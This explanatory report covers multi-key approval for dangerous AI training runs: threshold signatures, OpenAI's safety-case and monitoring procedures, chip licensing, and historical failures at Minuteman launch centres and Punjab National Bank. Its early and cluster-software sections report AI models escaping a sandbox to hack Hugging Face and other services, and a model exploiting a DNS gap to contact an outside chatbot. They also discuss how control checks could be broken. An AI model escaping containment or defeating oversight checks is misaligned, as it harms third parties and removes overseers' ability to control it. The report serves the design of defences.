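# How multi-key approval fails in practice, and what it requires for dangerous AI training

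## What multi-key approval is and how AI training runs are approved today

Multi-key approval is a rule that two or more people or bodies, called keyholders, must consent before an action can go ahead. Banks apply such rules to vaults and large payments, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and hospitals to some high-risk drugs. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that apply a version of the rule to frontier training runs, which are intended to produce a model at least as capable as the most capable existing ones.

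### Why a run can be dangerous before any release

Large AI models go through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge stored collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The tasks often involve writing and running code or using other software. During an RL run, many copies of an unfinished model therefore take actions on a company's computers before anyone knows quite what the model can do.

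Such activity has already done harm outside a laboratory. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. This was a test, not a training run, but training runs use much the same setup, with a capable model given tools inside a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain what the model does).

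OpenAI responded by slowing its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped RL training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold. OpenAI wrote that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It also disclosed that, before the incident, its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier RL runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. On August 7, while its model Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its own risk framework. A company can therefore discover partway through development that it is building a model with dangerous capabilities.

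Tests designed for release do not reliably catch these problems either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that a limited group of staff had begun to use. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and better monitoring.

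Some dangers do not depend on how a model behaves. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could steal and misuse a company's algorithmic discoveries even if the company never deployed, or even built, a dangerous model. Westover compares a check at deployment to a plan to brake only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expected. The comparison does not settle where the check should go, but it explains why one might want consent before the largest runs start and again while they continue.

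### What the extra keys are for

In computer security, the idea goes back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who in 1975 listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. If different programs, organisations or individuals hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection. They credited Roger Needham with recognising in 1973 that the principle applied to computers, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples from outside the field.

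For a training run, the single points of failure might look like this:

- Error: an engineer leaves a sandbox with a working route to the internet and does not notice.
- Malice: an employee starts a run with the monitoring switched off, in order to steal the resulting model or tamper with it.
- Haste: a manager approves a run on thin evidence because a competitor is about to release something.
- Coercion: a superior, a criminal or a government leans on the one person whose signature matters.

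A second keyholder does not help equally against error, haste and coercion. To catch errors, the second person has to look at the evidence rather than rely on the first person's signature. To prevent haste, they must not be working to the same deadline. These deadlines are real, and OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The extra key helps against coercion even before anyone examines the evidence, because more people would have to be coerced and each could truthfully say that their own consent would not be enough.

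Multi-key approval covers several arrangements that give different protection. A two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present or to act together. It does not restrict who requests the action, so two members of a training team could satisfy it by launching their own run together. Separation of duties prevents whoever requests an action from also approving it, but it can leave a single approver, who may be the wrong person. A quorum rule, written k of n, requires k of the n keyholders to consent. A company with three approvers might require any two (2 of 3) or all three (3 of 3).

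The choice of k and n trades safety against speed. Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder wrongly approves one dangerous run in ten and is unreachable one day in ten, independently of the others.

| Rule | Dangerous runs that get through | Days on which a sound run has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

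The 2 of 3 rule is popular because it is safer than a single keyholder and stalls less often. The 3 of 3 rule is by far the safest on paper, but it stalls more than a quarter of the time, so people are strongly tempted to bypass it.

All of these figures assume that the keyholders are independent, meaning that one keyholder's error, corruption or absence doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose one dangerous run in fifty comes with a test result that misleads everyone who reads it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several keyholders at once. At least 2% of dangerous runs then get through, however many keyholders there are. Under the 3 of 3 rule, the share of dangerous runs that get through rises from one in a thousand to about one in fifty.

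### How a threshold signature works

A company can write a quorum into its rules and trust people to follow it. It can also enforce the quorum technically, for example with a threshold signature, so that the computer cannot proceed unless k of n approvers consent.

An ordinary digital signature uses two numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that others use to check the signature. The signer combines the private key with a message to compute a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. In a threshold scheme, each of n keyholders has a share of the private key, nobody holds the whole key, and any k shares are enough to sign.

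The trick for splitting the key comes from Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*, and the 2 of 3 case needs only a straight line. Let the secret be 7. Choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, for instance y = 7 + 3x, and give each keyholder one point on it:

- the first keyholder gets the point (1, 10),
- the second gets (2, 13),
- the third gets (3, 16).

Any two points determine the line and therefore where it crosses the axis. With the first and third points, the crossing is at 3/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 16 = 15 − 8 = 7. One point alone is useless, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. A quorum of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and a quorum of k uses a curve of degree k − 1. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, which ensures that fewer than k shares reveal nothing about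 the secret.

If the keyholders pooled their points every time they wanted to sign, the full key would briefly exist on some computer, and whoever controlled that computer could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this. In the widely used Schnorr scheme, the main part of a signature is z = r + c·x, where x is the private key, r is a random number used only once, and c is a number computed from the message and a public value derived from r. Because x is only multiplied by c and added to r, the keyholders can compute z in pieces. Each computes zᵢ = rᵢ + c·wᵢ·xᵢ from their share xᵢ, their own random number rᵢ and the fixed weight wᵢ (the 3/2 and −1/2 in the example above). The pieces add up to a valid z without anyone assembling x.

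For a training run, the message would specify the model, code, data, amount of computing power and end time. The software that starts jobs would hold the public key and start nothing without a matching signature. If fewer than k keyholders were willing to sign, there would be no signature, however senior the person asking for one.

This guarantee is strong but narrow, because a signature requires k shares, which need not be held by k different people. One employee with access to two shares in a 2 of 3 scheme can sign alone. Anyone who creates the whole key before splitting it can keep a copy, so better designs have the keyholders generate their shares jointly. A valid signature also does not show that anyone understood what they signed or, in most schemes, which k keyholders took part. To know who took part, an organisation has to either keep a record alongside the signature of who approved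 exactly what, when and on what evidence, or collect k separate ordinary signatures and check each one.

A signature requirement stops nothing unless some part of the system checks for the signature. That part is called the enforcement point, and it blocks any action that lacks valid approval. For a training run, the enforcement point could be a meeting whose decision the staff obey, the software that starts and runs jobs on a cluster (the thousands of linked AI chips that carry out the training), or the chips themselves. People in a meeting can weigh arguments about risk, but anyone with the right computer access can ignore their decision. Enforcement in the chips would be much harder to get around, though a chip can only count operations and check numbers.

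### Approval in a meeting

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, is the most specific public description of a company's approval process for training runs. In it, OpenAI said it believed structured safety documentation should be required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The ideal form of this documentation is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases.

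*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in detail. The procedure applies both to starting a run and to continuing one, and goes roughly as follows.

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers alignment training (how the team keeps the model from learning bad behaviour, for example by finding and repairing tasks that reward cheating), containment (how secure the sandboxes and the infrastructure under them are) and live monitoring.
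2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
3. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs comes into force.

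The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of the run directly responsible for the safety case, and tie that responsibility to the leader's performance review. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to verify its contents. OpenAI is to keep tamper-proof records of what its models do in RL training, evaluations and internal use.

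The leaders' review is an n-of-n quorum, since one refusal is enough to stop a run. The dissent report partly achieves separation of duties by making someone other than the case's writer responsible for arguing against it. This adds more than a second signature would, because a reviewer must read the case to write an objection, and the leaders see the arguments for and against the run together. However, the dissenter and the leaders who hold the vetoes all come from inside the company, which affects how independent they are.

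When every reviewer must sign, a run waits until all of them have said yes. When reviewers hold only a veto, the run may go ahead while one of them is travelling or has not opened the file, if silence counts as assent. 卜 describes vetoes and does not mention signatures, so the process may be looser than "everyone must agree" suggests.

A bigger doubt is whether the safety cases that leaders judge can show that training is safe. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. At the time of publication, it was still putting the practices into effect and writing a framework to codify them. Westover goes further and argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous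 is safe. Westover expects judgements to be unprincipled and disputed, with heavy pressure to continue, and warns that companies may carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This criticism is aimed at a scheme in which outside auditors judge deployments. OpenAI's guidelines apply earlier, to training, so they partly address the complaint about stopping too late. They do not address the complaint about evidence, and neither does adding vetoes, because three people with no agreed standard of proof can all be persuaded by the same weak argument.

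Other companies have published less about the decision to begin a run. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions, based on capability and safeguard assessments. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, adds that Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission. The same comparison says that at Google DeepMind, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an "alert threshold", a test result suggesting that a dangerous capability is near.

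Google DeepMind's procedure begins with an existing model that has scored high on a test. The councils approve what the company does about that model, which is a separate decision from whether to train it. In those 2025 plans, neither company lists several people who must all consent before a frontier run starts, or describes software that would block a run without their consent. Google DeepMind also doesn't state there who gives the final go-ahead for a large run.

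Governments do not hold a key either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. None of the three requires a company to get permission before a training run, and all rely on companies' own figures for how much computing power they used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. The US had reporting requirements from October 2023 until a new administration revoked them in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before deployment, by agreement with the companies. Company policies written to satisfy such laws are similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California's and the EU's rules, applies to models that OpenAI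 has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal ones that might evade oversight.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-backed project have a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or disapprove key decisions, including training new models. The developers would also need an affirmative safety case at each checkpoint between stages of development. Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, the board would have power that the company's management could not withdraw. Its decisions still could not physically block a training run unless the computers were set up to enforce them.

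### Approval in the software that runs the cluster

Under OpenAI's August 2026 rules for alerts, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but a person still has to carry out the pause.

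That link failed on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model with restricted network access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used it to consult an external chatbot about a research question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models while it tested its fixes. It also abandoned further training of the model involved in favour of a fresh run.

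The guidelines that OpenAI published eight days later call for an automatic pause when an alert goes unacknowledged. That pause would not have stopped the model in this incident, because someone acknowledged the alert almost at once. The August rule is better because it depends on whether the teams have shown the alert to be false. An automatic version of that rule would have stopped the run after half an hour.

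OpenAI has also built a system to carry out a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool that tracks model workloads across the research infrastructure. It connects every research workload that involves inference, which means running a model to produce output. These workloads include data processing and the sampling that RL training and evaluations depend on, in which the model attempts its tasks. Once someone decides to intervene, Control Room halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and model output stops if Control Room itself goes down.

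That last property is called failing closed, which means that an action does not proceed if the safety system doesn't respond. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room can interrupt research across the company, including safe research. But letting jobs continue whenever Control Room was down would be less secure, because an attacker, or a model trying to escape, could get around the approval check by breaking Control Room first.

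The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. In the September incident, the alert and its acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes, and the failed shutdown took two and a half hours. A fast and reliable stop would have removed most of that delay if somebody had decided to use it. Control Room does not help if the team hesitates or explains the alert away.

Going by OpenAI's description, a system that connects inference workloads would also not necessarily cover pretraining, which adjusts a model to fit stored text and involves no model output. This gap matters less for immediate danger, because a model in pretraining is not using tools, but it matters more if the aim is to control who may create a very capable model.

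OpenAI presents Control Room as a way to track and stop work, and does not describe any rule requiring several people to approve a job before it begins. The leaders' vetoes and the 35-second stop are separate parts of the company's procedure, and the description of Control Room does not link them. An employee who started a run without a safety case would be breaking the guidelines, but someone would have to notice the run before anyone could stop it.

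Moving from a system that can stop jobs to one that blocks them without multi-key approval would not be a large technical change. If output already stops whenever Control Room is unavailable, each workload must somehow depend on a signal from it, and that signal could also depend on a valid k-of-n signature over the job's description. The main difficulty would be organizational. Researchers start jobs constantly, so a company would have to decide which ones are large or risky enough to need several keys, and then stop people from splitting one large job into many small ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, also focuses mainly on containing models in sandboxes during the research stage.

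If a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider could run the check instead, but a company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to do this. Ansari notes that providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, for billing. In cooperative settings, software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. No one has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their jobs, and it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads a run over several providers.

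### Approval in the chip

Chip-level proposals would make the hardware stop working without a licence. In the most detailed design that Ansari reviews, each AI chip contains thousands of small security blocks, and each block holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. To renew the allowance, a block generates a random number. The licensing body signs a licence that includes this number, and the block checks the signature against a public key permanently fixed in the chip during manufacture. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the block switches off circuits that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

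An alternative design puts a single "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published figures for how much the design would slow the chip. The cheapest option adapts the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed those counters for debugging and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them.

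With one licensing body, all of these are single-key systems. In a multiparty version, the chip would require several signatures, perhaps from the developer, a regulator and a foreign government, or one threshold signature that they can only produce together. That would be multi-key approval in its strictest form, because no company's management and no single state could start a large run alone. It would also be crude, because a licence of this kind permits an amount of computation rather than a particular experiment. The signatories would need some other way to learn what the computation would be used for.

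Chips that enforce these licences do not exist yet. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and puts on-chip metering, the basis of the licence designs, in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. A chip must be able to check licences before it can check several signatures on one, so the multiparty version cannot be further along. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. For most of the next decade, then, a company that wants to require several keys for a training run will have to build that requirement into its own cluster.

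## Minuteman missiles: an unlock code left at zeros and a two-person rule that crews broke

According to a former launch officer, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that ran the country's land-based nuclear missiles during the Cold War, left the lock on its Minuteman missiles open for years. SAC decided how to configure its own lock, as a company does when it builds an approval check into its own cluster.

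### How a crew launches a missile

The Minuteman is an intercontinental missile that the US has kept in underground silos since 1962. Two officers in a buried launch control centre look after ten missiles, and five centres share a squadron of fifty. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes a launch in two stages. The crew first enables the missile, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol. Then both officers turn their keys at the same moment, which sends a "launch vote" to the missile. The two keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Missileers*. The missile normally also needs a vote from a second centre.

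This amounts to a 2 of 2 rule inside each centre and roughly a 2 of 5 rule among the centres. However, one vote can be enough if only one centre survives an attack, or if the other crews do nothing to inhibit the launch, according to *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (Blair, 2008). In the second case, one crew could launch as many as fifty missiles. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later studied nuclear security at Princeton.

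The key turns show that several officers are willing to launch, but not that anyone ordered them to. Crews are supposed to check an order against secret codes before they act, but officers who had decided to launch without an order could skip that step. A lock at the enabling stage can stop them if it requires a code they don't have.

### The panel at 00000000

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that the crews did have the unlock code. He wrote that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to all zeros to get around them, and that everyone knew the combination. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, had recently told Blair that he had personally seen to the locks' installation. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?"

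Blair (2015) later backed the claim with Air Force technical manuals. The manual in force from June 1973 shows a "launch enable panel" with eight thumbwheels for digits, and gives their setting "under normal conditions" as 00000000. In step 5 of the launch checklist, a crew member enabled the missiles by turning one switch on this panel. The checklist did not mention an unlock code.

The manual had changed by March 1978. The thumbwheels now normally stood at P7P7P7P7P7P7, and a new step, 16A, required a crew member to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair dates the change to 1977, when SAC replaced the old panels. From then on, crews received the code in the launch order, and turning the keys without it would not launch the missiles.

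### What the Air Force denied

Blair's story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile. *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), a post on the popular history blog Commonplace Facts, adds that the Air Force's reply described enabling and launching as separate processes and said that the launch centres do not store the codes.

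Blair complained that the Air Force had presented this procedure to Congress as the practice of the 1970s without mentioning that the practice changed in 1977. If that date is right, the Air Force's description would be accurate only for the last few years of the decade.

The manuals, as Blair quotes them, support a good part of his account. In 1973 the wheels were set to zeros in peacetime, and crews had no instruction to move them before launching. By 1978 crews were instructed to do so. The manuals do not show why SAC chose zeros. The main evidence for what crews did with the wheels is memory. Blair recalled that his crew had to double-check that nobody had dialled in another digit by accident. The journalist Eric Schlosser wrote, in an essay republished by Common Dreams (2014), that more than one source had told him the launch code was 00000000 at every Minuteman site.

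It is also unclear whether the zeros were "the code". According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code for enable command" available to a second panel, which sent the command to the missiles. The zeros may have been that code, as Blair believed, or the equipment may have stored a different code and the zeros were just the position the wheels had to be in. The second possibility is a guess, but it would make the Air Force's sentence literally true.

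It would not make the missiles any safer, though. SAC's own history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, describes the modification as "removing the launch enable code from the LCC", or launch control centre, to end the centre's "independent launch capability". So whatever its digits were, the code had been inside the centre, and the crew needed nothing from outside to enable the missiles. That matters more than whether the digits were zeros, and the evidence for it is an official document rather than anyone's memory.

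Another dispute is whether the panel counted as a permissive action link (PAL), the military's term for a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The Defense Department's definition, which Commonplace Facts reproduces, covers any device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code, including equipment outside the weapon. A panel in a launch centre could therefore qualify, although one that crews could operate without entering anything prevented very little.

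The history also leaves unclear whether the panel was a PAL. Kennedy's order of June 1962 required PALs on American weapons in Europe, but Schlosser writes that it did not extend to weapons in the Air Force's sole custody. The Defense Department memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on fitting PALs to Minuteman until a feasibility report was ready. Schlosser dates coded switches on American missiles to the early 1970s, after McNamara had left office. If the panel was a PAL, SAC disabled a safeguard that its civilian superiors were relying on. If it wasn't, SAC may not have disobeyed any order, but McNamara was relying on a lock that did not exist. Either way, he was mistaken about how the missiles were protected, apparently for some forty years.

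A software check can fail in the same way. If a cluster's job launcher asks for signatures but still has a test setting that accepts any signature, an executive who sees the approval screen will think the rule is in force. The only way to find out is to submit a job without valid approval and see whether it runs.

### Why SAC did not want a lock

Schlosser describes an "always/never" dilemma in the control of nuclear weapons. The weapons must always be ready for use in wartime, but nobody must ever be able to use them without authority. SAC's commanders cared more about "always". They feared a missile that would not launch when ordered more than one launched without orders, so they preferred the risk of wrongful approval to the risk of lockout.

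They had serious reasons. A surprise attack on Washington might kill the president or cut communications before anybody sent the code. Because of this danger, President Eisenhower had let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons without contacting him if they were under attack and had no time. A top Air Force general also warned that enemy agents who understood the locks could use them to disable the entire Minuteman force. This is a fair point about common-cause failure, since a flaw shared by all the locks could affect every missile.

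The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, thought strict discipline was the best safeguard against unauthorised use. The military added a two-person rule and a screening programme for people with access to the weapons. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar who reviewed Blair's information, agreed that SAC had generally resisted technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use in a war. He said that, in hindsight, emphasising readiness at the expense of safety was "unwise in the extreme".

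SAC could have addressed its worry about lockout with an emergency route that was slow and hard to hide. According to Schlosser, American missile submarines have such a route. The crew normally needs a code from shore to open the safes that hold the launch keys, but if Washington has been destroyed and no code arrives, the crew can cut the safes open with a blowtorch. One or two people would find it difficult to do that unnoticed. A combination that every crew knows stops no one, and nobody can see from outside that the lock is useless.

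### Sleeping crews and Rivet Save

With no effective lock, much depended on the two-person rule. Blair wrote that crews had blatantly violated this rule by sleeping on duty "all along", and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

The rules on sleeping below ground changed over time, so "all along" goes too far. The Association of Air Force Missileers' *The Minuteman Missile Combat Crew Member* explains that the first Minuteman crews worked 24-hour shifts, and one officer could "rest" on a bunk in the centre. In 1965 the Air Force prohibited this in some versions of the system over nuclear safety concerns. It tried three-man crews for a couple of years. After that, two crews shared a tour of 36 to 48 hours, with one on duty below ground while the other slept upstairs. Sleeping below ground was a violation under those arrangements, which at least part of the Minuteman force used while Blair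 served.

The schedule made the two-person rule hard to follow. Craig Manson, a former missileer, told the National Park Service that it was "horrible". He said he alternated eight hours awake underground with eight hours upstairs, finished with a night shift and then sometimes drove three hours home.

It was also expensive, and SAC eventually changed the system to save staff. *Minuteman Missile Crew Fatigue and 24-Hour Alerts* (Storm and Gray, 1978), an Air Force medical study, noted that crews had been spending about a third of each tour off alert. Under a programme called Rivet Save, SAC went back to 24-hour shifts with a single crew, whose two members could take turns to sleep. The study followed crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from July 1977. They averaged 5.9 hours of broken sleep per shift and were moderately tired by the end, but recovered after one good night at home.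 Three-quarters preferred the new shifts, though some of the others thought crews worked better with both officers awake.

Because SAC let one officer sleep on duty, it had to modify the equipment to prevent an unauthorised launch during that time. Its history for 1977 describes two changes. SAC removed the enable code from the launch centre and installed a remodelled panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code. The crew would get this code in the same message that authorised the launch.

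If SAC had only reminded crews to stay awake, the only people able to enforce the rule at night, behind an eight-ton door, would have been the two officers who wanted to break it. A nap also leaves no evidence for an inspector to find the next day. The new system did not depend on the crew's good behaviour in the same way. A lone officer could not enable the missiles while a partner slept, and neither could an intruder who had overpowered them both.

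The change also helped against collusion, which a two-person rule cannot prevent. Before Rivet Save, two crews who conspired had everything they needed to launch. Afterwards they also needed a code from someone outside the launch centres, in effect another keyholder, who did not share the crews' boredom, exhaustion or loyalties.

Rivet Save protects against rogue crews but not against a rogue commander who holds the unlock codes. Blair pointed out in 2008 that the military, not the president, holds these codes and spreads them among various commanders so that an attack on headquarters cannot block a launch. This also means that more people can release a code without the president's order. Blair also thought that the naps still broke the two-person rule, and reported that the officer on watch quite often fell asleep too.

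### Open doors and shared answers

Once the Air Force allowed one officer to sleep, it had to protect the one still awake, so the launch centre's blast door has to stay shut whenever a crew member is asleep. In 2013 the Air Force confirmed that crews had broken this rule twice that year.

In the first case, in April at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, an officer left the door open to receive a food delivery from the site's chef, according to Fox 13's *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (2013). In the second, at Malmstrom in May, someone who came to do maintenance found the crew's deputy commander asleep with the door open. CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, which carried the Associated Press investigation, reports that the deputy first denied it, then confessed and said her commander had encouraged her to lie.

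These were the only disciplinary cases of the kind in at least two years, but officials told the Associated Press that other violations had gone undetected. One of the officers at Minot admitted to doing the same thing a few times before. The Air Force said its other safeguards had kept the missiles secure, which is plausible because an intruder would have had to get past armed patrols and a guarded lift shaft to reach the door. But crews who assume the other safeguards will hold have less reason to maintain their own. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who commanded the missile force, called the violations a problem of discipline rather than training.

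In a sign of wider trouble at Minot, the Air Force had already withdrawn launch authority from 17 officers there after a poor inspection, as Burns (2013) reported in *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers*.

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom had been cheating on their monthly proficiency exams. Investigators had found the answers by chance on the phones of officers suspected of drug offences. The Defense Department (2014) presented the results of the inquiry at a briefing in March. Four officers were at the centre of the ring, and the sharing of answers may have begun as early as November 2011. The inquiry implicated 100 officers. Investigators reviewed 88 of the cases and confirmed 79, including those of officers who had known about the cheating and not reported it. Nine leaders lost their posts and a tenth resigned, although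 none of them had taken part.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, Kowalski's successor, said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders sometimes based promotions on scores alone, so crews felt they had to get 100%. According to the inquiry's report, quoted in the Observer-Reporter, leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of helping officers who might fall short. Wilson said investigators found no evidence of cheating at other bases. However, they had questioned focus groups there, and when a reporter asked whether they had also asked individuals, Wilson did not say that they had.

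The cheating casts doubt on an assumption behind the two-person rule, that each officer will object to and report the other's misconduct, though it did not bring anyone closer to launching a missile. At Malmstrom, officers covered for one another for up to two years, and the scheme came to light only because of an unrelated drug case. Wilson blamed a culture in which crews believed that any error could end their careers. That belief gives officers a strong reason to hide their own mistakes and keep quiet about a partner's.

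## Punjab National Bank: shared passwords and collusion between approvers

At Punjab National Bank (PNB), India's second-largest state-controlled bank, approvals depended on passwords, and one employee could allegedly use two of them. A Minuteman launch centre guards against this by having two keyholes too far apart for one person to reach. Prosecutors say that staff at one Mumbai branch issued unauthorised guarantees from 2011 to 2017. PNB found out in January 2018 and faced losses of about $2 billion.

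### The intended procedure

The guarantees were letters of undertaking (LoUs). An Indian importer can often borrow more cheaply from a bank abroad than from one at home. The foreign bank agrees to lend because the importer's own bank promises, in an LoU, to repay the loan if the importer does not. PNB managers described the procedure in statements that Westminster Magistrates' Court (2021), in *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi*, summarised:

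1. The importer applies, with invoices and shipping documents.
2. The head of the branch approves the LoU if the importer has a large enough credit limit, or deposits cash to cover the full amount.
3. Staff in the foreign exchange department send the LoU to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments.
4. The staff also enter the LoU in PNB's main ledger, so that the bank knows what it may have to pay, and charge a commission.

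Step 3 normally has its own multi-key rule. One employee enters the SWIFT message, a second checks it, and a third verifies and releases it. Not every bank used all three people. In August 2016 the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), advised banks to decide which large transactions should need a third authorisation.

PNB's SWIFT system was not connected to its ledger. The system was the enforcement point, but it could send a message without a matching ledger entry. The foreign bank received a genuine message from PNB and could not see PNB's books.

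### One person with two keys

Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, joined the foreign exchange desk at PNB's Brady House branch in April 2010. The branch issued the first fake LoUs, worth $15.5 million, in March 2011. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigative police, counts 1,214 fraudulent LoUs by 2017, worth about $3.73 billion, for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi. The companies allegedly repaid loans raised on old LoUs with loans raised on new ones, so PNB's loss was smaller than that total. When the cycle stopped, 150 LoUs worth about $1 billion were unpaid. The $2 billion figure also includes guarantees for companies controlled by Modi's uncle, Mehul Choksi.

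According to CBI court documents described in Astro Awani's *Eyes wide shut*, Shetty had passwords that let him both send and review SWIFT messages. In at least some instances, a more junior official could do the same. Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reports that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level password without authority and shared it with people including directors of Modi's company. The confession is weak evidence because Indian courts do not generally accept a confession to police as proof against the accused, and Shetty's lawyer has said he is not guilty.

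If the allegation is true, one person could satisfy a rule meant to require two. In the earlier illustration, where each keyholder wrongly approves one dangerous action in ten, sharing a password raises the failure rate of a 2 of 2 rule from 1% to 10%. Even 10% is too low for fraud, because someone who wants a fraudulent message to go out will approve it every time.

The paperwork also disappeared, so anyone who later wanted to check an approval would have found no file. An employee of one of Modi's companies said that he delivered the LoU applications to Shetty and, on instructions from his office, collected the bank's original set several days later.

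### What 54 officials missed

PNB's own investigators blamed others besides Shetty. *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (Onmanorama, 2018) describes their 162-page report, which Reuters obtained. The report lists failings by 54 officials, from clerks to auditors and heads of regional offices. Police had charged eight of them by then. The investigators did not say whether the people who failed to monitor the branch knew about the fraud.

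Shetty stayed at Brady House for seven years, although PNB's policy limited officers to three years in one office. The bank issued three transfer orders for him but never moved him. An officer of his rank should have needed a more senior officer's approval for anything above 2.5 million rupees (about $40,000), yet he had unlimited approval powers, and the investigators did not explain how he got them.

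Bank rules also required staff to compare the day's SWIFT messages with the ledger by hand. The investigators wrote that this check "would have nailed the whole act at the incipient stage". The branch was supposed to send a regional office a monthly report on these checks. In 2017 the regional office received two of the twelve reports and still certified that the branch complied with the rules.

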